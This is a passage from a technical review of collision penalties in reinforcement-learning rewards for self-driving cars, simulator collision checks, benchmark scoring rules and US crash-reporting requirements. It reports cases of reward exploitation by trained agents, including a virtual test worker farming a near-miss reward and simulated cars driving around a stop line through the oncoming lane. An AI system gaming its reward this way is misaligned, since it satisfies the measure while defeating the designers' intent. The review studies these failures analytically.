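| Motorway driving | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
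| Racing game | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Junction with hidden traffic | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The original CARLA reward gave 1 point for each metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car, equivalent to losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It deducted 2 points, 100,000 times as much, for moving entirely into the wrong lane. In the motorway reward, overtaking another vehicle earned half a point, so twenty overtakes offset a collision.

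Knox and colleagues say that the racing game shouldn't be held to real-world safety standards. Excluding it leaves six failures among eight rewards for ordinary driving. They had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, and they left out discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training. They expect other assumptions to change the figures but not the overall result, which is plausible because the gaps are large. All nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so the review covers research from that period and not the unpublished rewards that companies use now.

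### The indifference point

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still permit very dangerous driving. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than parking. Suppose a fraction $p$ of drives arrive and the rest crash halfway. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, driving and parking score equally when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

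The solution for $p$ is the indifference point. At that point there are $p/(1-p)$ completed trips for each crash, and the crashed trip adds another half. For a trip of $L$ kilometres, the distance driven per crash is therefore

$$D = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)L.$$

Take a reward of 1 point per kilometre, a trip of 10 km and a crash penalty of $C$. A parked car gets 0 points, a completed trip gets 10, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway gets $5 - C$. Then

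$$0 = 10p + (1-p)(5-C) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{C-5}{10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D = C \text{ km}.$$

With a penalty of 100, driving and parking score the same if the car crashes once every 100 km, or once per nine and a half completed trips. That distance does not depend on the length of the trip. If the penalty is below 5, even a drive that is certain to crash halfway scores higher than parking. A designer who wants parking to score higher unless the car can drive 100,000 km per crash needs a penalty of 100,000.

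Penalties for lateness raise the crash rate at which driving still earns more reward than staying parked. If the parked car in this example loses 10 points for never arriving, and the crash penalty is still 100, driving and parking earn the same reward at one crash every 47.5 km.

The two rewards that passed the first test did badly on this one. At the junction with hidden traffic, the totals were −10.1 for a crash, −1 for parking and 0.8 for arriving, so

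$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = 0.835.$$

That is about five completed trips per crash. Each trip was only about 20 metres long, so the indifference point was one crash every 0.11 km. For the drive through a crowd it was one every 1.02 km. (The paper prints a total of −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its own reward formula gives about −2,342, which matches the published indifference point.)

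Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States crashes about once every 2,000 km. Under all nine rewards, a car that crashed nearly 2,000 times as often would still score higher by driving than by parking.

The indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. If the reward depends only on distance, a car that can avoid crashes by slowing down loses no reward by doing so, and training will favour the slower policy even if the penalty is small. But the size of the penalty matters when driving safely takes more time or reduces progress. With a low indifference point, a policy can also score well in training while crashing far too often for a real road.

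### A car that learns to stay parked

A high penalty can also keep the car from learning to drive. An untrained car might crash once per kilometre. If it gets 1 point per kilometre and loses 100 per crash, it loses 99 points per kilometre on average, so it scores better by standing still. Once it stops moving, it gets no more practice and never learns that skilled driving would score higher still. This is an argument for a lenient penalty, at least while the car is learning.

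Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it as the car improves. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would leave the beginner half a point per kilometre, enough to keep it moving. Once it crashes only every 200 km, the full penalty of 100 leaves it the same amount. The final penalty should reflect the risk people will accept on the road, because the task doesn't change with the learner's skill. This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues left it to later work to show that training succeeds this way.

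A car can also stay still because its reward gives it no reason to drive. Huang and colleagues trained one agent with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Parking and arriving both scored 0, so any risk of a crash made parking the better choice. In tests the agent averaged 0.45 km/h and covered about 1.5 metres per episode. Another agent had a hand-tuned reward that combined speed, lane position, smooth steering and collisions. It averaged 24 km/h but had 0.5 collisions per episode, at an average of 16 km/h.

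### Tuning until the car looks right

Knox and colleagues had descriptions of how the reward was designed for eight of the publications they reviewed, and all eight used trial and error. The researchers chose some terms and weights, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. Most penalties in the review did not come from a decision about acceptable risk.

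This can produce a penalty that works only in the conditions where the designer tuned it. If the designer tested each version with a short training run, the agent may find a way to earn more by driving dangerously in a longer one. The method also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm used to tune it. Knox and colleagues see no problem when designers learn something about what they want from the task by watching the agent, or when they are tuning temporary hints that they keep separate from the true reward.

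Researchers rarely separated the true reward from hints about how to drive well. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers studied in depth, eight included such hints, and none of the eight explicitly distinguished them from the true reward. Only three of the eight reported the total reward that their trained policies earned. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a car crashes because it learned badly or because it learned what the reward encouraged.

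Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term of the reward in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose each kilometre of travel is worth $1 and deaths are the only harm. A car that causes one death every 11.6 million km then scores the same as one that stays parked. That death rate is about four times the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, which is one per 30 million miles (48 million km). Pricing harm in dollars makes the trade-off explicit but doesn't guarantee an acceptable result.

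### When a finite penalty is enough

Making the penalty larger and larger might seem to do no more than make crashes rarer. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, show that a finite penalty can rule them out entirely in a system without randomness, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. They consider an agent that starts in the safe set, where it can still avoid failure. With a penalty $\lambda$ for failure, the agent maximises

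$$G - \lambda\gamma^{t_f},$$

where $G$ is now the discounted total of its other rewards and $t_f$ is the step at which it fails. If it never fails, it pays no penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty always makes the best policy safe. That policy also earns as much as any safe policy can, and raising the penalty further doesn't change this.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the reward at each step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that failure follows within $K$ steps once it has become unavoidable. By leaving the safe set, the agent can gain at most $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$ in other rewards. It pays a penalty worth at least $\lambda\gamma^K$. Leaving is therefore never worthwhile if

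$$\lambda > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{K}}.$$

On the slippery road from the braking example, a car travelling at up to 20 m/s can brake to a stop in five seconds, so it can't delay an unavoidable crash by more than 50 steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any penalty above about 165 is enough to offset the discount. If the delay could last 500 steps, the same calculation would give a penalty of about 15,000.

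Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that designers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty. They expect a penalty not far above the minimum to work best, because very large ones can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems. Their analysis leaves out the errors that a neural network makes when it learns these values. They cite a Safety Gym benchmark, in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed to keep costs within limits, as evidence that penalties can work in practice.

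Their result is hard to apply to a public road because careful driving can't prevent every crash. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and, however carefully it drives, other people's mistakes cause a crash once every million kilometres on average. If the crash penalty is below a million points, the car scores higher by driving than by parking, and it will sometimes crash. Above that, it stays parked. No penalty makes the car drive without ever crashing, but the indifference point gives the crash rate above which parking is the better choice for a given penalty.

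### A scrape and a fatal crash

A flat penalty also punishes a minor bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out. They compare several alternatives, which capture different parts of the harm.

| Penalty depends on | Separates a bump from a fast crash | Separates a wall from a pedestrian | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat) | No | No | Ignores severity |
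| What the car hits | No | Yes | The car has to identify it |
| Damage | Yes | Only if injuries count as damage | Very hard to calculate outside a simulator |
| The car's own speed, squared | Yes | No | Ignores how fast the other party is moving |

The reward for driving through a crowd used the last of these forms. A collision at $v$ metres per second subtracted $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$ points, so the penalty was 196,500 points for a crash at 14 m/s and 2,460 for a bump at 1.4 m/s. The squared speed is proportional to kinetic energy, and the 0.5 sets a penalty of 500 points for contact when the car is standing still.

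Scaling the penalty gives the car a reason to brake even when it can no longer avoid the crash. In the slippery-road example, full braking reduces the penalty under the crowd reward from 400,500 points to 80,500. A flat penalty would be the same with or without braking, apart from discounting.

The formula also penalizes one crash at 14 m/s as much as 80 bumps at walking pace. That may be reasonable for bumps into a garage wall, but not for bumps into pedestrians. A stationary car gets the same 500-point penalty whether a shopping trolley or a lorry runs into it. Both problems come from using the car's own speed as a proxy for harm.

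Other terms in the reward can work against the collision penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues found two publications in which the reward penalized hard braking for comfort. Such a penalty also applies when the car needs to make an emergency stop. They recommend a collision penalty, which can vary with severity and the type of road user, together with a continuous penalty for risky driving based on a measure such as time to collision.

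### Training without a collision penalty

Huang and colleagues removed the crash penalty to test their vision-language method, DriveVLM-RL, which gives the car a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1. One part of the score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP compares a view from above with descriptions of a clear road and of two cars that have collided. When a detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or an animal, a larger model also processes several recent camera frames to identify a danger, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead.

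The score sets the speed that the reward encourages. If $v_{\max}$ is the top speed, the speed term is

$$f_{\text{speed}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|v - s\,v_{\max}|}{v_{\max}}\right).$$

On a clear road with $s = 1$, the car gets the most reward at top speed and none when standing still. When $s$ falls to 0, it gets the most for stopping. The reward multiplies this speed term by three others, for lane position, heading and stability, each between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues chose multiplication so that good speed can't make up for leaving the lane. This works within each step, but rewards from different steps still add up, so a long stretch of good driving can outweigh a crash at the end.

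The experiment involved retraining three methods in a simulated town with 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles and 20 bicycles. The methods were DriveVLM-RL; VLM-RL, the group's earlier method, which uses only the comparison with fixed descriptions; and ChatScene-PPO, which rewards smooth driving. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not reduce the reward, and the episode continued. Hitting another vehicle ended the episode, so the car still lost any reward it might have received afterwards. Therefore, only the collisions with pedestrians and riders show what the agents learned when hitting something had no effect on the reward.

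| Without a collision penalty | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL | ChatScene-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes with a vehicle collision | 23% | 17% | 81% |
| Training episodes with a pedestrian or rider hit | 27% | 34% | 33% |
| Pedestrians and riders hit during all of training | 476 ± 176 | 608 ± 35 | 556 ± 11 |
| Distance per training episode | 865 m | 1,024 m | 1,390 m |
| Collisions per test episode | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
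| Average impact speed in tests | 0.69 km/h | 4.59 km/h | 3.91 km/h |

DriveVLM-RL hit the fewest pedestrians and riders, but late in training it still hit at least one in more than a quarter of its episodes. Its total varied so much between the three training runs that its lead is uncertain. It also drove the shortest distance. Dividing the share of episodes with such a collision by the distance driven gives roughly 0.32 per kilometre for DriveVLM-RL, 0.33 for VLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene-PPO. By this rough measure, ChatScene-PPO, which rewarded only smooth driving, did best.

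The test results give little sign that the penalty mattered much. DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 collisions per episode both in the main experiment and without the penalty, though its success rate fell from 57% to 50% without it. Collisions per episode also changed little for the other two methods, rising from 0.10 to 0.13 for VLM-RL and falling from 0.60 to 0.53 for ChatScene-PPO. Judgements of danger can't fully explain this, since ChatScene-PPO doesn't use them. Ending the episode after a vehicle crash may have discouraged crashes enough by itself.

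Which method did best in these tests depends on how collisions are weighted. With a flat penalty, VLM-RL ranks first because it had the fewest collisions. If the penalty for each collision is instead $v^2 + 0.5$, where $v$ is the average impact speed in metres per second, DriveVLM-RL ranks first because its collisions were so slow. Its penalty per episode is about 0.11, compared with 0.28 for VLM-RL and 0.89 for ChatScene-PPO. These figures are approximate, because squaring an average speed understates the effect of the fastest crashes.

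DriveVLM-RL's reward can also be put through Knox and colleagues' test. Suppose the car drives 1 km on a clear road at 23 km/h, its average speed in training, and earns the full point at every step. With ten steps a second, as in other CARLA studies, the trip takes about 1,560 steps. The car gets 1,560 points if it arrives, $780 - C$ if it crashes halfway, and 0 if it stays parked. The indifference point is then

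$$D = \frac{C}{1{,}560} \text{ km}.$$

In the experiment $C$ was zero, so a drive that ended in a crash halfway scored 780 points more than staying parked. The version with a penalty also fails the first test unless $C$ is above 780. Huang and colleagues describe the penalty only as a large negative constant. A penalty of 1,000 would be at least 1,000 times the reward for any step, but driving with one crash every 640 metres would still score the same as parking. Matching Knox and colleagues' estimate for the drunk teenager would require a penalty of about 3 million.

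## What counts as a collision in a simulator

The penalties above apply only when the simulator's code detects that two objects have touched. A programmer has to choose which shapes that code compares, how often it runs and which objects it covers.

### Overlap and contact

Many driving simulators draw a rectangle around each road user, seen from above, and test whether two rectangles overlap. In NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded traffic, a car has collided if its rectangle intersects another road user's at any step, as *iPad* (2025) explains. Other simulators use a physics engine, which computes the forces between solid shapes and detects when they touch. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, used a collision sensor in the CARLA simulator to end the episode and apply the penalty.

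NAVSIM moves the car according to its steering and acceleration and computes no impact, so when the car drives into a lorry, their boxes pass through each other. In a physics engine, the car stops, spins or bounces, so a second impact can follow if the episode continues.

A rectangle only approximates a car. It includes some air at the rounded corners, so two cars can "collide" while a few centimetres apart. A door mirror may stick out of the box and hit a cyclist without registering a collision. In CARLA, the boxes around light poles extend over the lane, so including them in a policy's observations would make an open road appear blocked. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, therefore left the poles out of the observations, and the policy occasionally drove into them.

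Some designers enlarge the boxes to add a safety margin. On Yan and colleagues' simulated highway, lanes are 3.5 metres wide and cars are 2 metres wide, so two cars side by side in the middle of their lanes are 1.5 metres apart. A margin of 0.5 metres around each car leaves 0.5 metres between the boxes, but with a margin of 0.8 metres the boxes overlap and every ordinary overtake counts as a collision.

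### Between two checks

The simulator checks for overlap only at its time steps. If an object of length $L$ travels at speed $v$ through a stationary object of thickness $w$, the two overlap for

$$t = \frac{L + w}{v}.$$

A check is certain to catch the overlap only if $t$ is at least as long as the time step.

A drone 0.3 metres long that flies at 10 m/s into a pole 5 centimetres thick overlaps the pole for 0.035 seconds. If the simulator checks for overlap ten times a second, the drone moves one metre between checks, so the simulator misses the crash 65% of the time and the drone flies through the pole.

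A car is long enough to avoid this problem in a direct hit. At 30 m/s it moves 3 metres between checks, but a car 4.5 metres long overlaps a post 10 centimetres thick for 0.15 seconds, so at least one check catches it. Glancing blows are harder to detect. Suppose two cars cross at right angles at 15 m/s, and the front of one reaches the other's path when the last 0.75 metres of the other car are still in the way. On a real road this would be a serious crash, but in the simulator the boxes overlap for only 0.05 seconds, so checks 0.1 seconds apart miss half of such crashes. On average, the policy then receives only half the intended penalty for them.

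The planned path is often even coarser. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), models in NAVSIM predict eight points, half a second apart. Checking only at those points would catch the car's collision with the post just 31% of the time. NAVSIM avoids this by simulating the drive between the points at ten steps a second.

Programmers can also shorten the time step, or test the whole area that an object sweeps between two steps. At 100 checks a second, the drone moves 10 centimetres between checks and can't pass through the pole undetected, but the simulator has to do ten times as many checks.

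### What a car can hit

A simulated car can collide only with objects that the simulator contains and the collision check covers. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, sets a scene's score to zero if the car is at fault in hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, and halves it if the car hits a static object. Kerbs come under a separate rule, which sets the score to zero if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area. A car that puts one corner over an empty pavement scores the same as one that runs over a pedestrian, and less than one that hits a barrier on the road. The rules have no category for animals or debris, and a dog or a lost tyre can count only if someone marked it with a box in the recording.

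In Sisask and colleagues' simulator, agents share the road with pedestrians and vehicles ranging from bicycles to buses. Hitting the road border has a separate penalty. The policy receives each road user as an unlabelled box, so it has to infer from size and speed whether the box is a pedestrian. Sisask and colleagues left out the labels because the sensors on their real car don't distinguish between classes of object.

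### The rules of five benchmarks

The main benchmarks differ in which collisions they penalize and by how much. nuPlan and Waymax run short scenarios taken from recorded traffic, while the CARLA leaderboards use longer routes through a simulated town.

| Benchmark | Collisions it excuses | What ends a run | Do other road users react? | How a collision affects the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA leaderboards | None | Arriving, running out of time, getting blocked or leaving the route | Vehicles do, but some pedestrians and cyclists don't | Multiplies route completion by a penalty |
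| nuPlan | Those not at fault | End of a short scenario | Depends on the setting | Multiplies the scenario's score |
| NAVSIM | Those not at fault, for example while stationary | End of 4 seconds | No | Multiplies the scene's score by 0, or by 0.5 for a static object |
| NAVSIM v2 | Those not at fault | As in NAVSIM, but groups of scenes share a score | Depends on the protocol | As in NAVSIM, with further multipliers for wrong-way driving and traffic lights |
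| Waymax | None | End of a short scenario | Depends on the setting | Adds to the share of scenarios with a collision |

None of these scores is a rate per kilometre. They are also hard to compare because the traffic settings differ. In *Waymax*, Gulino, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested their planners against both recorded and reactive traffic. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes NAVSIM v2 as a reactive test but reports results from the non-reactive protocol. According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), driving the wrong way for up to 2 metres leaves the score unchanged, driving 2 to 6 metres halves it, and driving farther sets it to zero.

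The same behaviour can raise a policy's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested the same policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. They point out that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan has no penalty for running a red light, and doing so can even raise the score, because the score rewards progress and penalizes hard braking. Bench2Drive, another recent suite, reports both a driving score and a success rate, which counts only runs where the car arrives on time without any traffic violation.

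NAVSIM's score combines safety with other aims:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is the factor for at-fault collisions, and DAC is the factor for staying on the drivable area. EP measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1. TTC is 1 unless the time to collision drops below a second, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

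Knox and colleagues' parked-car test also applies here. A car that stands still makes no progress but can score full marks for everything else, which gives it 7/12, or 0.58. A car that drives perfectly in 60% of scenes and hits someone in the other 40% averages 0.60, more than the parked car, even though with four-second scenes it has one collision for every ten seconds of driving. This matters little for ranking good planners, since human drivers score 95% on the test scenes. It matters more when developers use the score in training, as *iPad* does.

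### Which collisions are the car's fault

NAVSIM needs to exempt some collisions because its traffic can't react to the tested car. If the tested car stops for a pedestrian where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind follows its recorded path and hits the tested car. Counting that crash would penalize the tested car for a fault in the simulation.

Waymax has no such exemption, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues sorted the collisions themselves. Their policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or 0.42%. They attributed 104 to other vehicles that the benchmark controlled, for example when one swerved into the car. In 78 cases the scenario began with the car already in a collision, usually with a pedestrian. They considered only five both avoidable and the policy's fault. The rate is one collision in 236 scenarios if every collision counts, or one in about 8,800 if only those five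 do. They were judging their own policy, though they published videos of every infraction.

Sisask and colleagues report that recorded human drives result in collisions in 0.61% of Waymax scenarios when a formula controls the surrounding cars. The drivers are unlikely to have crashed once every 160 scenarios, so some of these collisions must come from errors in the recorded positions or from the simulated cars. A difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two policies may have the same causes.

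Exempting collisions that aren't the policy's fault can also change which policy looks safer. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, report at-fault and total collision rates for policies trained on different numbers of maps. In traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how drivers follow one another, a policy trained on 10,000 maps had at-fault collisions in 3.2% of runs, against 3.8% for one trained on 50,000, a difference within the margins of error. The total collision rate was 9.0% with 10,000 maps and 7.6% with 50,000, and the margins of error for those rates don't overlap. Someone who saw only the at-fault rates might conclude that the extra maps hadn't helped.

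### Seventeen years between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, at Apple, also report a much longer test in their own simulator, Gigaflow. The trained policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, over 3 million km, between incidents, at an average speed of about 20 km/h. For reference, they note that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, or as little as 24,800 km in San Francisco.

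The study's main text doesn't define an incident. Sisask and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the method, describe one as a collision or leaving the road. This definition is stricter than that of police records in one way, because it includes scrapes that drivers don't always report. But the simulated incidents are hard to compare with those in human driving because of the other road users in the simulation.

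The policy learned by self-play, in which every other road user was a copy of it. One network controlled the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 at a time, over 1.6 billion km of training. The designers gave each copy different weights for collisions, red lights and other terms in the reward, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. For the long test, they set the weights to prioritise safety for everyone. They also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and let the policy act more often.

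The 3 million km therefore come from a town where every driver is careful and follows the same policy. This resembles the assumption that everyone follows the rules, under which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety predicts no crashes.

The same policy did far worse among other drivers. Waymax scenarios are less than 100 metres long, so the 44,097 scenarios cover at most 4,410 km. The policy had 187 collisions, which gives at most 24 km per collision, or about 880 km if only the five at-fault collisions count. The distance between collisions falls by a factor of more than 100,000 when the traffic and the counting rule change, although benchmark scenarios contain more difficult moments per kilometre than ordinary driving, and faults in the benchmark caused many of these collisions.

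Sisask and colleagues showed how much collisions depend on the other drivers. They drew each vehicle's collision penalty at random between zero and a maximum, and counted crashes late in training. About 19% of random pairs include at least one driver with a penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, but these pairs accounted for 49% of collisions. A crash didn't end the episode for these low-penalty drivers, because only vehicles with a penalty in the upper half of the range had to stop after hitting another.

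Copies of a policy can also avoid each other without obeying traffic law. In 63 test scenes, two copies approached a junction on a collision course, one from a main road and one from a side road where it should have given way. They never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so a policy that never collides with its copies could still be dangerous around human drivers.

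### Crashes during training and afterwards

Yan and colleagues counted collisions during training separately from those after deployment, which here means testing the trained policy in simulation. Their car drove on a simulated highway at up to 10 m/s (36 km/h), in episodes of up to 40 seconds. The simulator gave it the exact positions of other vehicles, so none of the collisions came from perception errors.

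The method uses 11 networks, each restricted to a different set of actions. If the first network's choice breaks a safe-distance rule, a network with fewer options chooses again. The paper compares this method with several others, including plain reinforcement learning, a method that limits expected cost, and one in which a rule-based expert takes over from the policy when the car is in danger. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of episodes without a collision, first during training and then after deployment. In the last three rows, nearby cars may suddenly force their way into the car's lane.

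| Task | Plain | Cost limit | Expert takeover | Yan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0% / 8.6% | 89.5% / 96.9% | 91.4% / 89.1% | 100% / 100% |
| Merging | 0% / 97.3% | 84.6% / 57.1% | 94.2% / 48.2% | 100% / 100% |
| Exiting | 0% / 62.1% | 18.6% / 40.0% | 81.9% / 97.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 0% / 5.0% | 79.2% / 37.9% | 46.9% / 78.1% | 100% / 92.9% |
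| Merging, forced lane changes | 4.7% / 62.0% | 5.7% / 48.7% | 0% / 85.3% | 100% / 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 0% / 27.5% | 43.1% / 64.2% | 91.8% / 75.1% | 100% / 92.7% |

Collision rates during and after training don't predict each other. In the merging task, plain reinforcement learning crashed in every training episode, but the trained policy avoided collisions in 97.3% of runs. With expert takeover, the collision-free rate fell from 94.2% during training to 48.2% afterwards. A high collision-free rate also doesn't mean that the car completed its task. In the exiting task, the car trained with expert takeover avoided collisions in 97.8% of runs but took the exit in only 0.1%.

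Yan and colleagues conclude that their method stays collision-free in both phases. That is true for the ordinary tasks but not for forced lane changes, where the method crashed in 4.6% to 7.3% of runs after deployment. In a separate test with more lanes and forced lane changes, the collision rate was 13.4%.

The perfect training record in those conditions is puzzling. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and an episode has at most 320, so there were at least 1,560 episodes. A policy that crashes in 7.1% of two-lane runs would almost certainly have collided at least once in that many. The traffic or the car's behaviour must have differed between training and testing, and Yan and colleagues don't explain how. The training record therefore can't replace a test of the finished policy.

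### A learner rewarded for finding collisions

Testers can also use reinforcement learning to look for collisions. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, connected a real controller for a factory transport robot to a simulator and trained a virtual worker to walk into danger. They counted every collision between worker and robot as unsafe, except when the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind. They excluded these cases because neither reveals a flaw in the robot.

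A collision earned the worker between 100 and 200 points, depending on the speeds of the worker and the robot. The worker also earned $e^{-d}$ points at every step it spent $d$ metres from the moving robot, which was meant to guide the search. It learned to collect these smaller rewards instead of causing collisions. It stepped in front of the robot so that the robot's laser scanner triggered an emergency stop, moved away so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out.

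The worker can earn more points by staying close to a moving robot than by colliding with it. Suppose the simulator runs 20 steps a second and the worker stays one metre from a moving robot. Each step earns 0.37 points, so a full 30-second run earns about 220, more than any single collision. If the robot stood still half the time, the total would be about 110, still more than a slow collision earns.

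Huck and colleagues then rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each run. The exploit disappeared, and the average computing time fell by 19% to 61%. The worker had exploited the reward for near misses, and the definition of a collision stayed the same.

Sisask and colleagues trained cars in a simulator that penalized crossing a stop line on red. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the rest were by cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red but hadn't fully entered the junction when it did. CARLA penalized this, but the training simulator didn't.

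The number of collisions is a poor measure of how many flaws a tester has found, because a learner can cause the same crash over and over. Huck and colleagues therefore sorted collisions by direction, speed and the state of the robot's controls, such as whether the scanner had triggered. This gave nine types, or eight for a robot without a scanner. They ran the test from three starting positions with three scanner settings, which made 78 possible combinations of collision type, position and setting. The improved learner found 62 of these and random walking found 59, although the learner caused more collisions in 24 of 27 comparisons.

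Among other things, it found a gap between the areas that the laser scanners covered, and the worker used this gap to reach the robot without triggering a stop. An engineer can fix a flaw like that, so a list of types is more useful than a total.

### From one simulator to another, and to the road

A collision rate in one simulator doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. Sisask and colleagues judge that, on the CARLA benchmarks, their better policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as often as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy. On Waymax, Sisask and colleagues' policy collided in 2.20% of scenarios and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy in 0.43%. Small differences in vehicle behaviour can also affect how a policy performs. Sisask and colleagues' early policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. They fixed this by varying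 the strength of the steering and acceleration during training, without including that strength in the policy's inputs.

Evidence that a benchmark is valid can come entirely from simulation. NAVSIM compared its scores with those from nuPlan's simulator on 396 scenarios. Its scores matched nuPlan's better than did the distance between the planned path and a human driver's, a traditional measure. This suggests that a short simulation that takes little compute can replace a longer one, but it doesn't show that either predicts crashes on a road.

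None of these studies compares simulated collision rates with real ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that all their work took place in simulation, and that developers will need ways to transfer such policies to real vehicles before making claims about the physical world. Testing their figure directly would be expensive but possible. Showing with 95% confidence that a car has no more than one incident per 3 million km takes about 9 million km without an incident, by the earlier calculation for zero observed violations. A fleet of 100 real cars would cover that distance in about six months if they drove day and night at the simulated cars' average speed.

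## What counts as a crash on public roads

Crash counts on public roads depend on what companies, drivers and police report, because nobody can run an overlap test on a real street. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. The reporting rules for human drivers are looser, and drivers often ignore them, so the two sets of records are hard to compare.

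### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything if its steering or braking allegedly contributed to another road user's impact. The definition applies at any speed and regardless of fault.

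The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a driver keeps watch. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Failed attempts to engage the system count too. Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the software handed back control one second before impact.

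| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow-away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only damage, probably above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the company's vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
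| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the company's vehicle | No report | No report |

The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. A company no longer has to file a report when a van gently backs into its robotaxi, though it still does when the robotaxi backs into the van. The number of reports can therefore fall without any change in how the cars drive.

The report form has five grades for the worst injury: none, minor, moderate, serious and fatal. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, point out that these grades don't match the scale police use, which starts with K for killed and A for an incapacitating injury.

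Raw counts also include duplicates, as NHTSA warns. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents on private property, those where a person was driving, and those they didn't consider crashes, such as running over small debris. That left 736 with usable descriptions.

### From a scratched bumper to a serious injury

Teoh and colleagues asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the 736 crashes to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. The automated car was standing still in 429 of the crashes. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

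Police records omit many human crashes. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers fail to report over half of all crashes and about a third of those with injuries. Researchers can count other events instead, but each of these measures also has a weakness.

| Event counted | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | Records exist for human drivers across the country | Many drivers don't report, and the damage threshold was $300 in Arizona but $1,000 in California and Texas |
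| Insurance claim | Doesn't depend on the police | Depends on who makes a claim, and the data are seldom public |
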